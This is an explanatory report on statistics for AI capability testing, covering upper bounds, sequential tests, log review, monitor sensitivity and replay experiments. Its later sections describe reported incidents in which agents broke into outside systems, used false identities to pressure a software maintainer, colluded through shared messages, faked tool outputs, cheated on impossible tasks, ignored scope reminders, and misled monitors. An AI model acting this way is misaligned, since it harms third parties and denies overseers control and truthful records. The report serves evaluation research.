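The rule of thumb of 3/p runs for a rare outcome also gives an upper bound on the success rate of a system that has never succeeded. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A tester using the exact formula needs 299 runs without a success to exclude a 1% success rate, and 2,995 to exclude a 0.1% rate.

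In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a capability is absent as one to test statistically. The tester chooses a limit p₀ and asks whether k successes in n runs are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below it. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

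They also propose a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. Suppose a tester wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model with a success rate of 1%, and at least a 95% chance of clearing one with a rate of 0.1%. A fixed test can meet both conditions with 628 runs and an allowance of two successes. In a standard sequential test, the tester compares how likely the results so far are under each rate after every run, and stops when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 either way. If no run succeeds, the tester can clear the model after 326 runs. One success adds about 255 more runs, and two early successes end the test without clearing the model.

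The tester has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every success will eventually see 299 failures in a row, even from a model with a success rate of 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) notes that when the data determine the stopping point, the tester needs intervals designed for that case instead of ordinary ones.

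Testing several capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model had a 1% success rate on each of ten dangerous tasks, testing it 299 times on each would wrongly clear it on at least one task 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adjust for this with standard corrections, the simplest of which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of capabilities. Clearing the model on each of the ten tasks then takes 528 runs without a success.

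The strength of the evidence from a test with no harmful responses depends on which rates someone considers plausible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a harmful-response rate with half that rate. After 520 harmless responses, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14 if the two candidates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. In the first case, the clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response would be, because at a rate of 1% the tester would have expected about five harmful responses.

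Kaur also shows that a skilled attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of testers would draw out a dangerous capability from 90% of models that have it and report one for only 10% of acceptable models. If the team reports no such capability, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. The ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same shift at the lower pair of rates. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the team adapts each prompt to the answers so far. To measure the 90% figure, the testers need a reference model known to have the capability.

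### The bound covers only the conditions sampled

Suppose a tester draws 299 runs from system B's nine good regions. All of them pass, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. In the tenth region, B still fails every time. If all ten regions are equally common in use, the real failure rate is 10%.

Sampling in proportion to use corrects the overall estimate, but it gives a much weaker bound for each region. If a system passed all 30 runs in each of ten regions, the bound on its overall failure rate would be 1%, while the bound for any single region would be nearly 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an overview of drug-safety methods, notes that drug regulators can likewise apply the 3/n rule separately to groups defined by traits such as age and sex, with n as the number of patients in each group.

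The prompts used to test a language model can differ greatly from those it receives in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and Kaur acknowledges that the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Without evidence of how test prompts relate to prompts in use, a test that finds no harmful responses does not set an upper limit on how often they occur in use.

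Similar prompts within the test also weaken the bound. If 520 prompts form families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the families to get the exact figure.

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, also presented at ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when a tester can certify average performance in several environments at once. They prove that certification can be impossible for abilities that have to hold in every case. For instance, no list of correct sums guarantees that a model will add the next pair of numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.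 Bigger samples deal with only part of that problem, because a model that has the capability can still fail many times in a row if elicitation is weak.

### When a pass/fail test is the better choice

Sometimes a single success is enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what the system can do. If an agent breaks into a well-defended test network on its third attempt, the company only has to check that the success was genuine to know that it needs safeguards against that kind of attack. At a success rate of 10%, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success, and any map would need far more runs.

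A simple rule such as "no more than two successes in 628 runs" is also set in advance, so there is less opportunity to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. Someone fitting a map chooses the factors, their ranges and the shape of the surface. Two reasonable curves can put the boundary in different places, and a company keen to release its product could report the more favourable one.

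A fixed rule gives the most protection when somebody other than the developer chooses the tasks, because a developer could raise system B's score to 100% by leaving out its tenth region. NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's trade-press report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency tests models on data that developers cannot see, so the answers can't leak into training, and gives comparative results to the researchers who supplied the data.

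Fixed tests also make models easy to compare, because every model attempts the same tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always score models by the same criteria, but allows different prompts when the aim is to get each model's best performance. An adaptive test may give every model different tasks, so the comparison depends on a statistical model of task difficulty. NIST finds that a simple average gives valid confidence intervals for performance on similar questions. Its more elaborate statistical models give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

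Comparing two models region by region can also require an impractical number of prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. Repeating the comparison in each of ten regions would take about 37,000 per model.

The table matches common decisions to methods. Several of them need a map and a pass/fail test in sequence.

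| Decision | Suitable method | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a dangerous capability at all? | Pass/fail runs with strong elicitation, ending at the first success | That the success is genuine |
| Can the company treat a dangerous capability as absent? | A pass/fail test with a limit and stopping rule fixed in advance | Elicitation, coverage of conditions and the number of independent runs |
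| Is the new model better than the old one? | The same private task set for both | That the tasks still separate strong models |
| Is the overall failure rate acceptable for a known mix of work? | Pass/fail runs on a random sample of that work | That the mix has not changed |
| Which work can the firm hand over without supervision? | A map, followed by new runs at the proposed limits | That the factors match the causes of failure |
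| Where should the firm set a limit on document length? | An adaptive search for the boundary | That performance doesn't drop suddenly between tested lengths |
| Which conditions should developers fix first? | A factorial design | Interactions that the design cannot separate |
| Do any combinations of settings break the system? | A covering array with repeated runs | Failures that need more factors than the array covers |
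| Does the system give the same quality of answer every time? | Repeated runs on close variants of each task | That the variants keep the same meaning and difficulty |

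## Learning from near misses and off-protocol runs

Maps and pass/fail tests both assume that each run went as planned and that its score describes what happened. A *near miss* is a run that came close to a harmful or failing outcome without reaching it. An *off-protocol run* is one in which the test conditions or the system's actions departed from the test plan. For the coding agent, a score of 1 or 0 leaves out something important in four kinds of run:

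- The agent fails after substantial progress. It reproduces the bug and finds the faulty file, but its fix breaks another function.
- The agent succeeds despite a serious mistake. It fixes the bug after deleting the firm's only copy of a log.
- The run takes place under the wrong conditions. The agent has internet access that the plan ruled out.
- The agent acts outside its permitted scope. It changes a file that the instructions put off limits.

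These kinds can overlap, so it makes sense to record each as a separate yes or no. An agent that has internet access by mistake and uses it to break into another company's systems has both run under the wrong conditions and acted outside its scope.

### Near misses in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to learn from them alone. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the state of the reactor. The core survived because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found and isolated the leak after about 20 minutes. Judged by its outcome alone, the event was a pass, but a similar sequence at Three Mile Island 18 months later melted about half of the core.

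Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that estimates how close each near miss came to an accident. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

The same reasoning can turn an upper bound into an estimate. Suppose the coding agent deletes no customer data in 3,000 runs, which puts the rate below one in 1,000. In 30 of those runs, however, a permission check blocked a command that would have deleted customer data. If the check fails one time in 50, the estimated rate of deletion is 1% × 2%, or one in 5,000. For a customer without the check, it is one in 100. The calculation assumes that the check is no more likely to fail in these runs than in others, which is doubtful if the agent keeps looking for a way around it.

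NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff since 1976. The reports are good for discovering hazards, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. Lists of AI incidents have the same limitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many comparable runs there were.

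People also tend to draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it succeeded without trouble, and lower when it failed. In a second experiment, people who learned that a Mars rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive it through another one, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

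### Mistakes in solved runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks to find out what can't be seen from agents' scores. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led it away from a solution. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

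| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No single decisive mistake | About 810 | 588 |
| An identifiable first mistake | 343 | About 780 |

About 30% of the solved runs therefore contained a mistake that could have ended in failure. Recovery depended strongly on the type of task. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing software test exposes errors that the agent's own reasoning missed. Within each type of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons tentative because the samples are smaller.

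This suggests adding test coverage to the coding firm's table of factors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake of this kind in 20% of runs and passes all the others. It would pass 94% of runs if it had a 72% chance of recovery, but only 84% if it had a 19% chance. A map based only on well-tested code would overestimate the pass rate on the rest of the code.

The 588 runs that failed without a decisive mistake make up about 43% of all failures. They went wrong gradually, so a tester won't find a single step at which the agent broke down. The number of milestones reached and the reason the run ended are still useful for these runs. An agent that runs out of tokens just before the last milestone may be close to the boundary, and a larger budget would test that. An agent that reaches the same milestone and then repeats a useless command until time runs out probably needs a different remedy.

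The tester should count streaks of wrong steps separately, because the total number of wrong steps depends on both how often an agent goes wrong and how long it takes to recover. In software tasks, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong step, so each new error starts a streak of 1.7 wrong steps on average (1/(1 − 0.404)). In computer use, the average streak is 2.4 steps.

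Some solved runs also did damage. In one, an agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search would have missed 77% of them, and 54% were at steps the annotators had marked as correct. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible destructive action. Even 3 runs is about 0.3% of solved runs, above the coding firm's limit of one in 1,000. Most of the runs used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best, so current rates may differ.

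### Reading the logs

Finding such runs requires the *log*, the record of what an agent received, did and produced. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a score alone can mislead. It can be too high because the agent looked up the answers or too low because a tool was broken. It also may not show harmful actions the agent took on the way to a correct result.

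Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They read the logs of 13 models and found flaws in 25 of the tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Their strict score counts a task only if the agent passes it five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. This implies an average below 2% on the flawed tasks, mostly because of the test rather than the agents.

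Kirgis and colleagues developed their criteria from tasks that almost every agent failed, so their review is probably better at finding flaws that reduce scores than at finding flaws that let wrong answers pass.

Removing the flawed tasks gives a better estimate of ability, but their runs can still be useful for mapping the operating envelope. If a task turns out to have no permitted solution, the tester can move its runs to the "no permitted solution" level in the coding agent's factor table and check whether the agent stopped, kept trying or cheated.

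Log analysis at this scale relies on AI judges, which also make errors. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. That may be true, but judges can still disagree widely. In results from Rahman and colleagues on 600 software runs, 51% of the runs had failed. Based on the published accuracy figures, GPT-5.5 flagged 69% of the runs as failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 25%.

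A tester can correct for this with a sample that people have labelled by hand:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and f is the share of other runs it wrongly flags. For GPT-5.5, s is 0.820 and f is 0.548, so the corrected share is (0.687 − 0.548)/(0.820 − 0.548), or 51%. With a judge this inaccurate, an error of 2 points in the flagged share changes the corrected share by 7 points.

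Kirgis and colleagues point out that when a behaviour is rare, such as deleting a database, people can check every flagged case by hand. False alarms therefore matter little, and the evaluator should concentrate on not missing real cases. The tester can then estimate the total number of cases by dividing the number confirmed by the sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that get flagged.

### Ten of 122 runs at the UK institute

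In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the real internet across 10 of the runs. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

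Ten of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent and shared one underlying rate, but the models clearly had different rates. The counts below follow from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
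| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The 8% is an average for this mix of models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for more of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. To take an invented example, if one of the first 20 Mythos 5 runs broke the rules before any of this material was online, and eight of the next 23 did so afterwards, the rates would be 5% and 35%, and the average of 21% would describe neither condition. Leftover material from earlier runs would then need to be a factor in the map, and the interval for Mythos 5 in the table would be meaningless.

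The conditions also differed from the plan, because in a number of runs an error in the prompt made the agent believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, but some agents broke the rules even when they had the information they needed. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions can't be the full explanation, because five models with the same access made no such attempt in a total of 44 runs, though that is weak evidence about any one model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, 2026) later tested eight models in a simulation of the most serious run.

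Zero harmful outcomes in 122 runs would by itself put the rate of harm below about 2.5%. The near misses are more informative. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful, so the same behaviour could have led to a successful attack if a maintainer had been less careful.

AISI had seen a similar warning in an earlier study of cheating. During a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating rates in that study ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI tested its monitor on examples people found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed, and treats the rates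 as lower bounds.

### The incident Anthropic missed

AISI knew which 122 runs it had to check, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to search 141,006 runs in which internet access was possible to find those that had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

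In August, while preparing transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. A search can miss an incident by leaving out the run or by failing to recognise what happened in it. The first search had left out this run, so a more accurate judge would not have caught the incident.

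Six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000, is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when the connection is open but the prompt says it isn't. The rate should be calculated only over similar exercises that met those conditions. If there were 600 of them, to take an invented figure, the rate would be 1%. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company, so they are weaker evidence than four separate cases.

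Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is limited evidence of the search's sensitivity, because a search with a sensitivity of only 47% would still find all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also already knew about these incidents, and unknown ones may be harder to spot.

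Some behaviour makes an incident harder to detect. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated assertions that its surroundings were simulated persuaded the monitors too. If a monitor misses more cases in one setting than in another, it can produce a false boundary. Suppose agents break the rules in 2% of runs in each of two settings, but the monitor catches 90% of cases in one and 30% in the other. The observed rates would be 1.8% and 0.6%, so a tester with a limit of 1% would wrongly place a boundary between the settings.

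In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. By September, partly because of edited replays, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that they had acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A tester should therefore keep the original log so that a later reviewer can classify the run again.

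### OpenAI's warning on 27 June

The clearest case of a missed warning began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents in training received tasks that required files they couldn't access. Some left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some reached the internet. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation. The on-call responders advised that stopping it was not required.

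The store stopped working on 4 July because of the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

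The decision on 27 June resembles the pattern in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, because the agents had broken through a safeguard but had not yet caused serious harm outside the company. However, the responders may have had other reasons for their decision, and a warning always looks clearer after the event. To judge how seriously to take such an alert, OpenAI would have to count all similar alerts, including those that led to nothing. Even if only one in 200 came before a break-in, pausing every time would be worthwhile if a break-in did more harm than 200 pauses.

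Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test.

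At most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, compared with 58% of those that used the message board and more than 90% of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack. The last two figures describe agents that could read one another's messages, so they can't be used to predict what an isolated agent would do. Access to other agents is therefore a factor to include in the map, and 700 agents working together are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

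METR's findings also have limits. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine the events in May or the company's response. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI judges, which missed some cases of tampering that the researchers already knew about.

### From an unusual run to the map

A tester who finds an unusual run can deal with it in five steps:

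1. Record the actual conditions.
2. Classify the run.
3. Count all comparable runs, including the uneventful ones.
4. Estimate how many similar cases the search would miss.
5. Decide whether the run joins the fit or calls for a new factor.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the permitted targets before a run and keeping network records as well as transcripts. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, so it is harder to tell when an agent exceeded its permission. Separate network records are important because agents can tamper with a transcript. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had made a command appear to return something it hadn't.

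The tester also has to establish who changed the conditions. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and Anthropic did so by mistake, so access was a factor in both cases. OpenAI's agents obtained access themselves, so in those runs it was a response. If a tester reclassified those runs under an "internet access" level, the map would show access as the cause of behaviour that came before it.

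When classifying a run, the tester should note whether a safeguard ended it early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A run that ends this way is neither an ordinary failure nor a clean run, because nobody knows how far the agent would have got.

After an off-protocol run, the tester searches the configuration records for every run with the same deviation, whatever its outcome. If the tester added only the runs that caused trouble, the failure rate under the unplanned conditions would appear to be 100%.

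The tester can reassign some of these runs to another level of the factor. Suppose a typing error capped 40 of the coding agent's runs at 2.5 million tokens instead of 12.5 million. The factor table already contains both levels, so the tester enters the runs at 2.5 million, much as DeLoach and Micol entered the true pitch angles in their missile test. Leaving the runs at the wrong level would distort the estimate of the factor's effect. In the half-fraction, tools raised the pass rate by 10 points. If tools had been available in a fifth of the runs labelled "no tools", the estimate would have been about 8 points.

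Other runs expose a condition that isn't in the table. Suppose the tester finds an agent that copied a fix from the internet, although the prompt said it had no access. The records show that a faulty setting left the connection open in 60 runs, and a monitor finds copied fixes in four of them. The tester checks the monitor on 30 logs known to contain copied fixes, and it catches 24, or 80%. Dividing four by 0.8 gives a corrected estimate of five of the 60 runs, or about 8%.

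The tester shouldn't add the 60 runs to the "also use the internet" level, because agents at that level know they have access. In the faulty runs, open access and a false prompt always occurred together, so their effects are aliased. To separate them, the tester needs a new factor for whether the prompt describes the agent's access correctly, and new runs that vary this factor independently of access. Until then, the tester should leave the 60 runs out of the fitted surface but keep them in the record with their actual conditions.

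## Replaying an off-protocol run with conditions changed

To separate the effect of open internet access from that of a false prompt, the tester needs new runs, but they don't have to start from the beginning. A language model generates its next action from the text in its context, so the tester can cut the transcript of an unusual run at a chosen point, change one thing and let the model continue. Each continuation is a *replay*. Replays with and without the change form a single-factor experiment.

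Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such experiments on three of the incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a restart point, such as the turn before the model first acted outside the exercise.
2. Write altered versions of the transcript, each with one change, such as an extra line in a tool's output or a new instruction from the user.
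3. Sample many continuations of the original transcript and of each altered version.
4. Score all the continuations by the same rule and compare the rates.

A language model scored the replays. When a replay lasted more than one turn, another Claude model simulated the tools' outputs, so no replay touched a real system. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the tester instead resets the agent's environment to its exact state before a chosen step, substitutes one action and lets the agent continue on its own, repeating this several times. Real outputs are better evidence than simulated ones, but testers can't reset the public internet to its state on the day of an incident.

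Replays of the unaltered transcript are the control group, and they can show that the obvious interpretation of a run is wrong. In one incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run doesn't show that the model generally stops once it knows a target is real. It might still have stopped later in the replays. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

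The tester also has to decide how large a difference counts as an effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour by editing prompts, counts an edit as having an effect if it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if the change is 15 points or less. Some of the edits with no effect had looked promising enough for the investigator to test, so a plausible explanation of an odd run still needs testing.

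### Realism cues and a scope reminder for Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. If that stated belief caused its actions, changing the belief should have changed them. Anthropic restarted the run at action 58, when the model was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to a harmful plan. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, then sampled five turns.

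At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and signs of a real system raised that share to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays regardless of those signs. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, and the signs again made no significant difference.

When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. A tester who had tried only the weaker cues would have concluded that realism did not affect this model's actions.

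In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction.

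The model's apparent disobedience, rather than the reminder's distance, may explain this result. The turns between the reminder and the restart point must come from the original run, because a model that had read the reminder would usually have stopped at the first one. The edited transcript therefore seems to show the model reading an instruction and ignoring it up to three times. This apparent disobedience increases with the reminder's distance from the restart point, so the two effects are aliased. A tester could separate them by filling the gap with harmless turns that stay within scope. Until someone does this, the 40% is a poor estimate of how well a reminder holds in a fresh run, where the transcript would show disobedience only if the model had actually disobeyed.

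The exact shape of the decline is also uncertain. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which is what 20 replays per condition would give. If that was the number, the drop from 90% to 55% is hard to explain by chance, but the drop from 55% to 40% has a standard error of about 16 points. The results are much stronger evidence that a reminder works best when it is recent than they are for any particular curve.

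### Authorisation cues for Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tried three changes to the model's transcript: a domain registration record showing that the business was several years old, a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, and a note from the operator prohibiting access.

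| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record (realism cue) | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| No-access banner (authorisation cue) | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's prohibition (authorisation cue) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Assuming 48 replays per condition, which fits the published percentages, the banner lowered the rate of action by 46 points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 64. The registration record lowered it by 2 points, with an interval from a 21-point fall to a 17-point rise. Authorisation clearly mattered at this point in the run. The evidence that realism didn't matter is weaker, partly because the interval is wide and partly because Opus 4.7, when asked whether the company was real, already said yes in 89% of samples, so a record confirming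 it added almost no new information. A fairer test of realism would make the company look fictional.

The two authorisation cues also differ in more than strength. The banner appeared in a tool's output and the prohibition came from the user, so the drop from 23% to 0% could be due to the source, the wording or both. The banner also described a production system, so it is partly a realism cue.

Given the results for both models, a tester who wanted to prevent both incidents would choose an explicit instruction over more evidence. Anthropic had given its testing partners similar advice in August, asking them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The prompts in all four incidents contained the claim. None of the published replays changes that sentence at the start of a run, so the effect of changing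 it is still unmeasured.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Anthropic also inserted sentences into the internal research model's reasoning before an action. The model backed off in every replay after a sentence saying the environment was real, in none after a sentence saying it was a simulation, in 14% after a neutral sentence, and in 5.5% with no inserted sentence. The difference between the last two rates suggests that inserting any sentence may have had some effect, so the neutral sentence is the better control.

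Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that editing a model's reasoning by hand had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. They recommend sampling continuations until the model itself writes a passage with the desired content, then continuing from that one. This would have taken few samples here. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the research model debated whether the internet was real, the model concluded that it was simulated 75% of the time, so about one sample in four would have reached a different conclusion in the model's own words.

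Changing the options open to the model also had a large effect. The research model's target had shut down partway through the run. When Anthropic edited the instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. In replays from the later point where the model debated whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time. The factor table should therefore include whether an agent has an accepted way to give up.

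### AISI's replays with up to 16 clarifications

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* varies the evidence in finer steps. AISI's researchers replayed the most serious run from their own July incident, starting from the summary that an agent writes of its earlier work when its context fills up. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications to this summary, in steps of two, such as that the software maintainer the model was targeting was a real person with no link to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels, using random combinations of clarifications, for a total of 225 replays per model.

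Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays. In separate questioning, the same model needed only about four clarifications before it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. A boundary based on the model's answers would therefore lie near four clarifications, but one based on its actions would lie beyond the 16 tested.

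Random combinations are a good choice because they can reveal which clarifications matter, but Mythos 5's behaviour barely varied, so there were no effects to separate. Some clarifications are facts about realism and others are statements about scope, so the number of clarifications doesn't measure either one. The zero level also differs from the original incident, because AISI first removed misleading words such as "persona" from every version of the summary.

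### Fresh runs in a simulated exercise

A replay estimates how likely a model is to continue from a given transcript, including the harmful actions already in it, but not how often the model would get into that position. This distinction matters even more when a model continues another model's transcript. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed in 100% of replays and Mythos 5 in about 23%. At the point where the research model turned to unrelated systems, Opus 5 declined in almost none and Mythos 5 in about 38%. This is an interaction between model and situation, so a tester with only one of the transcripts might have confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order.

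Anthropic therefore built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and ran each model from the start. Another AI model, the *auditor*, simulated the environment. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant a malicious file or break into a third party's system. Over 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The 2-point difference between the two newer models is too small to distinguish them, given a standard error of about 5 points, but the gap between them and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance.

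The table sets these results beside Anthropic's test of escapes from a simulated test environment and AISI's evaluation of 100 other simulated hacking scenarios.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted escape (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
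| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate in each column, so its poor result doesn't depend on one scenario. The rates for Mythos 5.1 range from zero to a third, so a single figure for how often it misbehaves is meaningless without the conditions. Part of the difference between the first and last columns comes from what was measured, because Anthropic counted a fake identity as severe harm and AISI's column includes only the last stage of an attack.

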